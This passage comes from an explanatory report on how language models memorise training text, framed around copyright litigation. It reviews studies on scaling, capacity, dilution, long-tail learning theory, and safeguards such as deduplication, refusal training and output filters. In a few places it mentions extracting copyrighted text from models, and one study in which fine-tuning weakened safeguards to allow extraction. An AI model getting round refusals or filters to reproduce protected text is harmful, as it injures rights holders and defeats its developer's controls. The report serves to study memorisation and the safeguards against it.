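so 5,179 attempts can make a lucky match at most 5,179 times more likely. When Cooper and colleagues scored unseen novels on Llama 3.1 70B, no fifty-token passage had a probability above about 10^-21. Multiplying that by 5,179 gives about 5 × 10^-18, which is still negligible. GPT-4.1 would have different probabilities, but hardly different enough to close such a gap. And the team made these attempts only to obtain the first reply. After that they simply asked for more.

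The objection is stronger when the prompts are long and the recovered text is short. The authors' expert prompted the models with passages from the books, and a few hundred words of a novel make the next sentence easier to guess, even for a model that wasn't trained on it. For short matches, it would help to know how often the same method works on books the models weren't trained on. Guessing can't explain a match as long as the 1,899 consecutive words recovered from *A Game of Thrones*.

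OpenAI's objection is also sound as a claim about what customers receive, and the results of 250 million forced prompts are not a sound basis for estimating what ordinary users see. Tests on unreleased models or with special settings are evidence about the weights rather than the product.

However, artificial conditions don't always inflate the result. Refusals and filters hide text that a model has memorised, which is why GPT-4.1's *Harry Potter* score covers only the first chapter. The consumer version of a product can also be less protected than the version for software developers. In an early trial, Ahmed and colleagues extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ordinary ChatGPT website, but could not do so reliably through the developer interface. They treat this as an informal observation and give no detailed results. *Gatsby* is also out of copyright in the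 United States, so OpenAI may have had no reason to block it.

### Which models have been tested since

Most of this evidence concerns models that companies have since replaced. The latest model in the New York cases is GPT-4o mini, and the latest in the Munich ruling is GPT-4o. Another study, which used a method called RECAP to reconstruct copyrighted text, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, according to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*. These are of much the same generation as the models Ahmed's team tested. In March 2026 *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported large-scale extraction from leading models after further training had weakened their safeguards, which is a different test from prompting a model as its developer supplies it.

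Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the plain-request test on a newer commercial model. An outsider who sees a refusal from a newer model can't tell whether the model has memorised less or its developers have only become better at blocking the output.

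## Do larger models memorise more, and does more data dilute it?

No one has yet tested the newer commercial models, so the best guide to how much they have memorised is how memorisation changed as earlier models and their training sets grew. Based on those changes, some researchers expect memorisation to get worse because a larger model can store more, while others expect it to fade because developers keep adding training text, which leaves less of a model's capacity for each passage.

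### The case for growth

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) made the best-known case that larger models memorise more. The team tested four open-weight models trained on the Pile, ranging from 125 million weights to GPT-J's 6 billion. These models are small by today's standards, so the results now matter mainly for their pattern. The team ran the greedy extraction test with prefixes of several lengths and 50-token suffixes.

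Most passages in the Pile have few copies, so a random sample contains hardly any that occur hundreds of times. The team therefore built a special sample with equal numbers of passages at each level of repetition, up to about 900 copies. On this sample, the results for the four models fell almost exactly on a line:

share extracted = constant + 19 percentage points × log10(number of weights)

This trend is log-linear, meaning that multiplying the model's size by a given factor always adds the same number of percentage points. A doubling adds 5.7 points whether the model starts with one billion weights or a hundred billion. Memorisation also rose log-linearly with the number of copies and the length of the prefix. GPT-J completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

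The line must eventually bend, because a model can't complete more than 100% of the special sample. The model with 1.3 billion weights completed 40%. By extrapolation, a model with 130 billion weights would complete 78%, and one with 13 trillion would complete 116%. The four models had at most 6 billion weights, so their results can't show where the line bends. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found log-linear growth and other work that found growth in direct proportion to size, so even the line's shape is unsettled.

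Extrapolating also assumes that only the model's size changes. Carlini's four models shared one training set, but developers have since enlarged their training sets along with their models. The 19-point figure comes from a sample full of repeated text. In a random sample of the Pile, with prefixes of 950 tokens, the smallest model completed 4% of the passages and GPT-J completed 7%, a rise of less than two points for each tenfold increase in size.

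Some of those completions are good guesses. GPT-2 XL, which was not trained on the Pile, completed 2% of the same passages. After allowing for this, Carlini and colleagues concluded that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. The 1% figure that Meta gave the Copyright Office seems to come from this estimate, though the team offered it as a minimum.

Newer studies have also found that larger models memorise more than smaller ones in the same family. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights trained under the same conditions. The smaller ones memorised less, and exact extraction from them was too rare for a stable comparison. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families whose training data is public. The OLMo 2 model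 with 32 billion weights had memorised about two and a half times as many of the sampled passages as the one with 1 billion.

Size predicts memorisation much less well across model families. Chen and colleagues found rates that differed by a factor of up to 100, from nearly 10% for StarCoder, which was trained only on computer code, down to the first OLMo models. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that a model with 66 billion weights from Meta's OPT family had memorised a smaller share of the Pile than their own smallest model, which was about 500 times smaller. Meta had removed duplicates from OPT's training data, which overlapped only partly with the Pile.

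### What a larger model adds

A developer might be able to predict which passages a large model will memorise by first training a smaller, cheaper one and checking whether it reproduces, say, a customer's phone number. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, using the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order. They ran the greedy test with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix.

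The first two columns of percentages below come from their results. The last follows from dividing the second by the first.

| Pythia model | Its memorised passages that the 12B model had also memorised | The 12B model's memorised passages that it had also memorised | Passages memorised, relative to the 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| 410M | 94.0% | 40.1% | 43% |
| 1B | 93.1% | 51.2% | 55% |
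| 2.8B | 90.9% | 65.8% | 72% |
| 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90% |

If a small model memorises a passage, a large one therefore probably will too, but the large one may well memorise a passage even if the small one doesn't. Even the 6.9B model missed a fifth of what the 12B model memorised. It also memorised some passages that the 12B model did not, so the larger model memorised more in total but not everything that the smaller one did.

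Memorisation also grows much more slowly than model size. The 12B model has about 170 times as many weights as the 70M model but had memorised only five times as many passages.

The kind of text memorised also changes with model size. Chen and colleagues sorted memorised passages into free-flowing prose, text with a set style such as legal documents, and strictly structured text such as code. Structured text dominates in most model families, but the share of prose rises with size, from 5.5% in Pythia 1B to 8.6% in Pythia 12B. Code is often predictable, and the study had no comparison with unseen text, so its totals probably include some passages the models guessed rather than memorised. The rising share of prose is harder to explain by guessing, and most of the lawsuits are about prose.

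### The case for dilution

The argument for dilution starts from a limit on how much a model can memorise in total. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure that limit in bits. They trained models on random strings, because a model that has learned English can predict much of an ordinary passage it has never seen, and it's hard to separate that skill from memorisation.

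Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048. A token like that takes 11 bits to write down, so the whole string takes 704. Knowing one random string is no help with another, so a model can predict a string better than chance only by having stored something about it. For each string,

bits stored = 704 − log2(1 / probability the model gives the string)

A model that is guessing gives the string a probability of 1 in 2^704 and has stored zero bits of it, while a model certain of every token has stored all 704 bits.

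Morris and colleagues trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings and added up the bits it memorised. The total rose, then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete strings. With a set ten times larger than the one at which the total levels off, the model can store only a tenth as much about each string on average.

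Capacity grew roughly in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits at the usual numerical precision. Doubling the precision, which doubles the storage the parameters need, raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits. The models in these capacity tests had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and those in the tests on ordinary text had up to 1.5 billion.

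For their tests on text, Morris and colleagues removed every repeated passage from a web collection and trained models on samples of different sizes. Models trained on very small samples could complete every training passage from a 32-token prefix. As the samples grew, the completion rate fell until the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. The team concludes that all the remaining successes came from generalisation.

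That conclusion holds for the data they used but not for real training sets, since OLMo 2 32B recited far more of its Wikipedia training passages than of unseen ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that Morris and colleagues removed all repeated passages, which are the ones models memorise most often.

### How firm is 3.6 bits?

Other studies report lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that found a model stored 2 bits per parameter when it saw each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that another small family of models stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

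Basareh and colleagues trained small models on up to 49,920 invented facts and searched hard for the best training settings. The number of facts a model could hold grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. This seems at first to contradict the idea of a fixed rate. They blame insufficient training for the less favourable scaling in earlier work.

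However, the most striking version of this result doesn't count the weights in the table that holds one such list for every person, place or thing in the facts. In the largest model, that table contains 99% of the weights. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the weights, their larger models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off. That is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate.

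These figures describe what a model can store after many repetitions of the same data. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, a set of strings just large enough to fill the 6.9-million-weight model would have passed through it about 57,000 times. Developers repeat most training text far less often, so a commercial model may store much less than its capacity allows.

### A book is a millionth of the total

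It is still worth working out what 3.6 bits per parameter would mean for a large model. This is an extrapolation, to a model 3,500 times larger than any in the capacity tests and from random strings to real text. Take a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the size and reported training set of Llama 3 70B:

capacity = 70 billion × 3.6 = 252 billion bits

average per training token = 252 billion / 15 trillion = 0.017 bits

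Now take a novel of 100,000 tokens. A token of English takes far fewer than 11 bits to pin down, because a good model can already rule out most continuations. If we assume 3 bits per token,

size of the novel = 100,000 × 3 = 300,000 bits

share of capacity = 300,000 / 252 billion = about one millionth

Training gives more capacity to repeated passages. If it divided the capacity equally, each token of the novel would get less than one per cent of the bits it needs, and nobody could recover a page. One novel is small enough for the model to store whole with no noticeable effect on the average number of bits per token. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the novel would need only about five millionths of the capacity.

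The random strings could not have shown this, because every string was equally common and equally hard to predict. Morris and colleagues predict that nobody can tell from a modern model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) whether an average passage was in the training data. The prediction does not cover unusual text, such as a famous novel.

Capacity limits how much a model can memorise in total. At 3 bits per token, 252 billion bits could hold 84 billion tokens of distinct text, or 840,000 such novels, if the model stored nothing else. That is about 0.6% of 15 trillion tokens. A tester could still extract a larger share of the training passages, because a model that has stored a software licence once can complete every copy of it in the training data.

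### More text around the same number of copies

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested how quickly memorisation of a particular passage fades as the training set grows, which the capacity argument doesn't show. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted passages from books, biographies, test questions and other texts into the training data, randomly assigning each to be left out or to appear between 1 and 256 times. They also removed documents that already contained the inserted text, so that they knew the number of copies. Random assignment let them separate the effect of repetition from that of simplicity, since texts that are repeated often may also be simpler.

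For the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. The larger models memorised more than the smaller ones and needed fewer copies to do it. Each forecast is therefore right about its main factor.

The result also depends on how memorisation is measured. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but a difference in exact recitation appeared only at 16 copies. Wei and colleagues conclude that the frequency of a passage relative to the size of the training set determines the risk. If that held exactly at larger scales, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would be equivalent to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, but nobody has tested this over such a range.

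When a passage appeared in training also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained additional 1-billion-weight models, inserting the passages during only one part of training. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than if the same copies had been spread throughout.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found similar forgetting with test questions. They inserted questions into the training data of a 124-million-weight model, some of them 144 times, and kept training on other text. The model at first did far better on these questions than on unseen ones. After enough further training, it had no detectable advantage even on the questions it had seen 144 times. They also showed questions four times to a partly trained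 OLMo model with 7 billion weights, which raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. It lost 87% of that gain in the first 13% of the remaining training.

Unlike Wei and colleagues, Bordt's team found the strongest effect for questions spread throughout training, even compared with questions near the end. They measured multiple-choice accuracy in a smaller model, which may explain the difference.

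Forgetting looks much weaker in the Pythia models, which trained on text as it occurs on the internet. Biderman and colleagues tested Pythia 12B on passages from roughly the first sixth of its training. The finished model still remembered 92% of the passages it had memorised by the end of that stage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also reports that much of Pythia's memorisation happens early in training.

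The experiments differ in whether the early passages appeared again later in training. Wei and colleagues made sure that theirs did not. A passage that Pythia memorised early was probably a common one, such as a licence, so the model would have kept training on copies of it. Biderman also found that the early checkpoint had memorised only half of the early passages that the finished model had memorised, which fits this explanation.

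Dilution therefore works best for text that stays rare as the dataset grows, such as a password that someone once posted on a forum. It is much less reliable for popular text. The number of copies stayed fixed in the Hubble experiments, but when a developer collects five times as many web pages, the new pages will contain more quotations from famous novels, and perhaps additional copies of the full text.

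Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that as models become more capable, two documents with the same meaning increasingly act like duplicates, because they change the weights in the same way during training. Larger collections contain many more such pairs. This suggests that a count of exact copies understates how much repetition a large model encounters. The study measured training quality rather than verbatim recall, so it doesn't show that paraphrases help a model memorise exact wording.

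### Repeated training and mixture-of-experts models

Counting training tokens can also exaggerate dilution. As developers run short of new text, many train on some or all of their data more than once. A second pass over all the data doubles the number of tokens, but it also doubles how often the model sees each passage, so no passage makes up a smaller share of the total.

The usual measure of size has also become ambiguous, because many recent models are mixtures of experts. These contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token, so they have far more weights in total than are active at any one time. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) found in *Mixture of Parrots* that adding experts while holding the number of active weights fixed kept improving memorisation, while the benefit for reasoning levelled off.

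Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, tested how mixtures of experts respond to repeated data. They kept the amount of training constant and reduced the amount of distinct text, so the models saw the same text more often. Ordinary models with 80 million weights predicted unseen text slightly worse once they had seen the training data eight times. Mixtures of experts with the same number of active weights began to get worse at four repetitions. They were better than the ordinary models when the data was repeated little, but worse by 32 repetitions.

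A model's total size explained how it responded to repetition. An ordinary model with 200 million weights responded much like mixtures with 158 million and 244 million weights in total, although those mixtures used only 80 million at a time. Jha and colleagues trained mixtures with up to 8.5 billion weights and measured prediction errors instead of extracting text. At very high repetition, errors on the training data fell almost to zero, which points to memorisation. The total number of weights is therefore probably a better guide to how much a mixture of experts can memorise than the number it uses at a time.

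### When models and data grow together

Developers usually enlarge the model and the training set at the same time. A well-known rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, calls for about 20 training tokens per weight. Under any such fixed ratio, the average capacity per token doesn't change:

bits per token = 3.6 / tokens per weight

At 20 tokens per weight, this gives 0.18 bits per token, whatever the model's size. The average falls only if training data grow faster than models. That has happened, since the 70-billion-weight model above was trained on more than 200 tokens per weight.

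Bordt and colleagues tested models whose size and training data grew together at the Chinchilla ratio. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model scored on test questions it had seen in training than on unseen ones.

| Weights | Questions seen 4 times | 12 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
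| 1.6 billion | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

For questions seen 4 or 12 times, the advantage over unseen questions grew at first as models got larger, then levelled off, even though the number of copies was fixed and the largest model had about 13 times as much training data as the smallest. The advantage shrinks in the last column because the larger models did better on the unseen questions. Every model still answered about 96% of the seen questions in that column correctly, so the drop is not a sign of forgetting. The team says the results show no clear pattern. They cover only fairly small models and measure correct answers rather than verbatim recall.

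The OLMo models offer a less controlled comparison at larger scale. Chen and colleagues found that OLMo 3 had a lower rate of memorisation than OLMo 2 models of the same size, which they attribute to its larger training set. Because the difference in rates was small, they still expect OLMo 3 to have memorised more passages in total.

A change in the training method can remove the link between model size and memorisation. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained with a method that leaves some tokens out of the training objective, so that the model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. The developers inserted passages from old books into the training data, and neither model recited them above a baseline level, however often the passages had appeared.

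With ordinary training, larger models memorise more in total, but the amount grows more slowly than the number of weights. When training data grow faster than model size, models memorise less per training token on average, and they are less likely to memorise a passage whose number of copies stays fixed. When data and model size grow in proportion, the total should rise while the average per token stays about the same. A famous book can be an exception to these trends. Llama 3.1 70B is about the same size as Llama 1 65B and was trained on more than ten times as much text, yet it has memorised far more of the first *Harry Potter* novel.

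## Does learning from varied data require memorisation?

These trends show when models memorise more or less, but not why training makes them memorise at all. In the *Times* case, OpenAI described regurgitation to the court as a problem of "memorization" or "overfitting" (learning the quirks of the training data at the expense of performance on new data), according to a copy of the filing on HackerNoon. It said that its researchers address the problem partly by making their datasets diverse enough. But according to one body of theory, a learner has to memorise some of its data to be accurate, precisely because the data are diverse. If that theory applies to language models, more varied training sets could increase memorisation.

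### Why a learner can't ignore what it has seen once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made the argument for classifiers, programs that attach a label such as "bird" to an example such as a photograph. Most categories contain many kinds of example. There are thousands of bird species, and people photograph them close up, in foliage and against the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Any dataset with a long tail contains many kinds that appear only once.

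Some of these single examples are worth learning from. In a dataset of n examples, a kind that makes up one case in n will typically appear about once, and it will also make up one in n of the cases the classifier is later given. Other single examples belong to kinds so rare that the classifier will almost certainly never be given another. A learner can't tell the two apart from one example, so to benefit from the useful ones it must learn the labels of the others too.

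Feldman's definition of memorisation concerns only the label:

mem(i) = P(correct label for example i, after training with i) − P(correct label for example i, after training without i)

An ordinary photograph of a plane scores close to 0, because the model can learn to classify it from other photographs of planes. An unusual one scores close to 1 if the model classifies it correctly only after training on it.

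The theorem then sets a minimum for the error of any learner:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E is an average over the frequencies that kinds might have. The chance that a kind appears exactly once in n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that have appeared once. Each once-seen example that a learner gets wrong therefore raises its error rate on future cases by τ₁, on average. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds seen more often.

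Some labels in the training data may be wrong. Ignoring single examples then does less harm to accuracy, but still does some, as long as the given label is still the most likely one. In that case, a good learner will also memorise some wrong labels.

### A thousand examples

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, in which 200 kinds appear once and 100 kinds appear twice. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, gives the share of future cases that will come from the once-seen kinds:

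share ≈ 2 × kinds seen twice / n = 2 × 100 / 1,000 = 20%

We can see why by removing each example in turn, treating it as a future case, and checking whether its kind appears exactly once among the other 999. It does for both examples of each kind seen twice, which makes 200 of the 1,000 examples.

The 200 once-seen kinds thus have an average frequency of 0.1% each, which is the value of τ₁ here. A learner that ignores them would have to guess the label in 20% of future cases. A random guess among ten labels is right a tenth of the time, so the learner would lose about 18 percentage points of accuracy.

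The result depends on how many kinds appeared twice. If only ten had, the same 200 once-seen kinds would account for about 2% of future cases, and ignoring them would add little error. Feldman also proves a version of this, showing that when no kinds have a frequency near 1/n, ignoring single examples adds negligible error, however many there are.

Feldman also considers a dataset of n examples, half from kinds with a frequency of 1/n and half from kinds with a frequency of 1/n². If n is 1,000, we would expect about 184 examples from the more common kinds and 500 from the rarer ones to be the only example of their kind in the dataset. The kinds those 184 belong to make up 18% of future cases, while the kinds the 500 belong to make up 0.05%. A learner that knew the frequencies could skip the 500, but one that doesn't know them has to memorise nearly three useless labels for every useful one.

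Feldman models a more realistic long tail with a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy in a ten-label problem where even the best learner gets 15% of cases wrong.

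### Is memorisation the same as overfitting?

Established theories of learning seem to support OpenAI's choice of word. According to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), several of the best-known theories treat limited memorisation as a key factor in generalisation, meaning good performance on new data. The paper also notes that Feldman's line of work finds memorisation necessary in certain cases.

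Both can be right, because the established theories mostly limit the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Feldman shows that the average memorisation score is almost exactly equal to this gap. A model that gets 100% of its training examples and 80% of new ones right has an average score of 20%. A model that gets 75% of both right has an average score of zero, even though it is less accurate on new data.

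Devansh Arpit and colleagues concluded in 2017 that learning doesn't need memorisation. They found training techniques that made it harder for a network to fit random labels but hardly affected its accuracy with true ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted their true training labels almost perfectly, while getting at most 78% of new examples right. The networks must therefore have memorised many of the true labels, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without memorisation.

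### What image classifiers lose without the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, each on a random 70% of the images. For any image, they could then compare the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't. This let them estimate the score without retraining the model many times for every example.

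About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Training without them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, whereas removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. Memorised images therefore contribute more to accuracy than average, but only by about 0.8 points. A model trained without the most heavily memorised third of its data can still be nearly as accurate. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only what a model needs to come close to the best possible accuracy.

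The more specific prediction is that a memorised example should help with a few new cases of the same kind. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of training and test images in ImageNet where training on the first image made the model much more likely to classify the second correctly. These pairs included 1,462 different test images, about 3% of the test set, and for 1,298 of them only one training image had such a large effect.

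On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, they removed the training images in such pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the loss came from the test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. They found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety.

Some of the benefit is an artefact of how the data was split. The strongest influences were nearly always between near-duplicates, or photographs from the same series, that had ended up in both the training and test data. A model would get less of this help with truly new photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs looked like different pictures of similar things.

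Evidence from privacy research supports the same conclusion. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the model, which also limits memorisation. Feldman cites a 2017 result in which it reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. He accepts that better methods could close part of such a gap. The theory also predicts that accuracy will fall more for rarer groups in the data, and other researchers have observed this.

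### Storing details that don't matter

A label takes only a few bits to store, and remembering that a photograph shows a bobsled harms nobody. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed two tasks in which a learner has to store the example itself, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one task, each example is a list of yes-or-no features, say 10,000 of them, and the learner has to say which cluster the example belongs to. Each cluster fixes the values of a few hundred features, and the rest are random for each example. A learner with several examples from a cluster could look for the features that never change, but a learner with only one can't tell the fixed features from the random ones, so it has to keep a large share of all 10,000.

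The other task is a simplified form of language modelling. Each kind has its own hidden string of random bits. The learner sees an opening stretch of the string, and must later predict the next bit after another opening stretch of unknown length. Since any bit might be the one it needs, it has to store them all. For a string of d bits without noise, Brown and colleagues prove that

bits stored ≥ (d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

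where ε is how far the learner falls short of the best possible accuracy, and h(2ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability 2ε. If the string has 1,000 bits, a perfect learner must store about 500, which is the average length of what it saw. A learner that falls one percentage point short still needs about 430.

These results apply to every learning method, not just neural networks. They set a minimum on how much information about its training data a model must hold, but they don't prove that anyone could extract it. Brown and colleagues also tested extraction by attacking simple classifiers they had trained on artificial cluster data. On average, they recovered over 97% of the bits of the examples that appeared only once in the training data.

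The tasks differ greatly from real text. In a random string, no bit helps to predict another, whereas most of a sentence can be predicted from grammar, subject matter and other sentences. Brown and colleagues also assume that the kinds are independent of one another, which they call a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without that assumption.

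### How the requirement falls with more examples

The results of Brown and colleagues depend on kinds that appear only once. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out what happens when a learner sees more of each kind. They measure excess memorisation, which leaves out whatever the model has learned about the kind in general:

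excess memorisation = I(model; training examples) − I(model; kind)

I(A; B) is the information, in bits, that A carries about B. The table shows how much excess memorisation an accurate learner needs for one kind with d features and m examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Type of cluster | Excess memorisation required | Four examples compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Features that follow a bell curve | d/m | 1/4 |
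| Yes-or-no features that each lean slightly one way | d/m, then almost none after about √d × log d examples | 1/4 |
| The fixed features of Brown and colleagues | d/4^m | 1/64 |

With more examples, the learner can average out the noise and keep only the most informative features, so it needs to memorise less. This need falls especially fast in Brown and colleagues' task, because each new example rules out about half of the remaining coin flips.

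The requirements for different kinds add up. With 1,000 equally common kinds of the bell-curve type and 1,000 training examples, about 368 kinds appear exactly once, and the total requirement is nearly 500d bits. With 10,000 examples, usually no more than one kind appears exactly once, so the older result barely applies. Under the newer result, the requirement is still roughly 100d bits, which is a lot of information but only about 1% of the dataset.

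### From labels to passages

Feldman and colleagues connect their results to language models by noting that a language model is also a classifier, whose label is the next token. Many contexts are rare, so the long-tail argument should apply. For example, if only one web page gives a minor composer's birthplace, a model has to learn it from that page to answer questions about it. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that many realistic tasks need both general rules and memorised facts. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorising rare examples may also help a model handle new combinations.

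But learning a birthplace is very different from learning the page word for word. To recite a fifty-token passage, a model has to predict fifty tokens in a row correctly, and most of that exact wording is no use for predicting other text. By the Good-Turing reasoning, memorising once-seen passages verbatim helps only if many passages appear exactly twice in the training data. An ordinary paragraph from an obscure novel will probably never appear again.

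Most of the passages that researchers extract also fall outside the long-tail argument, which concerns examples seen once, because extraction works best on text with many copies. In its filing, OpenAI compares regurgitation to Americans completing the line that begins "I pledge allegiance", which they can do because they have heard it so often.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) comes closest to measuring Feldman's kind of memorisation in text. It compares how well a document is predicted by models that were trained on it and models that weren't. The researchers trained 400 models and found that high-scoring documents were mostly unconventional, such as text in capitals, tables and multilingual pages, as *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports. This fits the long-tail theory. But the measure is designed to exclude common text. A software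 licence that appears thousands of times would score close to zero even if a model could reproduce it word for word, because removing one copy makes no difference. The models were also far smaller than today's.

Other evidence suggests that a language model can do without most verbatim recall. Models trained on deduplicated text lose little accuracy. The *Apertus* method prevented verbatim recall even for passages repeated 128 times and with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that a method called Memorization Sinks confines memorised sequences to particular neurons, which makes them easier to remove without harming general language ability. These findings don't contradict the theorems, because a model can retain the facts on a page without retaining its wording.

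Memorising repeated text verbatim improves the next-token prediction that training rewards, so "failure" isn't quite the right word for it, though the developer may not want it.

### What richer datasets would change

"More diverse data" can mean more examples of the same kinds or more kinds of example, and the two have different effects. Feldman calculated how much error is added by limiting memorisation in three Zipf-distributed datasets with ten labels, where every memorisation score was capped at one half. The number of kinds seen only once, also shown in the table, follows from the same assumptions.

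| Kinds | Training examples | Kinds seen exactly once | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | about 1,260 | 3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | about 1,020 | 1.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | about 5,970 | 3.1 points |

When the number of examples grows fivefold and the number of kinds stays the same, fewer kinds appear only once, and memorisation matters less. OpenAI seems to have this effect in mind. When the number of kinds also grows fivefold, nearly five times as many kinds appear only once, but they make up about the same share of the data as in the smallest dataset. The theory therefore gives reason to expect more memorisation in total if new kinds keep arriving as fast as new examples, but not to expect the share to rise.

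It isn't clear which case describes the growth of real training sets, because there is no obvious way to count the kinds in a collection of web pages. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, also says it is unclear how far the necessity results extend to typical datasets. In experiments reported in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), models moved from memorising to generalising as their training sets grew, but a surprising number of tokens remained highly stable afterwards.

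Training on more varied text will probably lead a model to learn more isolated facts, including some about private people. Whether it also reproduces more passages word for word depends mostly on how often those passages recur in the new text, which the long-tail theorem doesn't predict.

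## Do developers' safeguards make memorisation rare?

Developers can reduce how much text ends up in a model's weights by deleting repeated passages from the data before training or by changing the training procedure. They can also train the finished model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and they can check its replies before users see them, but these two measures only make memorised text harder to obtain.

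### OpenAI's four measures

In its September 2026 brief on the authors' case, OpenAI describes four measures, two of each kind.

| Measure | What OpenAI says it does | What it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Removes repeated passages from the training data, including near-verbatim ones since GPT-3 | Text in the weights |
| Training choices | Goes through the whole training set before repeating any excerpt, and uses dropout and weight decay | Text in the weights |
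| Refusal training | Trains the model to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted content | Text that users receive |
| Bloom filter | Compares replies with a list of passages that the models are prone to regurgitate | Text that users receive |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps shrinking the weights towards zero. Both make it harder for a model to fit the quirks of a single example, but they should help much less with a passage that appears many times in the training data. OpenAI concedes that training can't distinguish an idiom such as "the grass is always greener" from a popular copyrighted passage, so a method that favours common patterns will tend to favour famous sentences too.

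OpenAI calls the four measures "highly effective", citing internal evaluations of the refusal training and the low rates in the ChatGPT logs. But the logs reflect all four measures at once, so they can't show how much any one measure changed the weights. Researchers have tested the effect of deduplication separately.

### Removing repeated passages

In a 2022 study, Katherine Lee and colleagues removed repeated runs of text from training data and found that models then reproduced training text verbatim about a tenth as often, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that they also found that a small part of the text in large web datasets is repeated a very large number of times, which helps to explain why removing a modest share of the data can have such a large effect.

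Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues also studied deduplication in 2022, as a privacy measure. Diwan, Wang and Alabi cite that work in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* for the point that text appearing only once is almost never practical to extract. The survey notes, however, that several studies found some memorisation even with little or no duplication.

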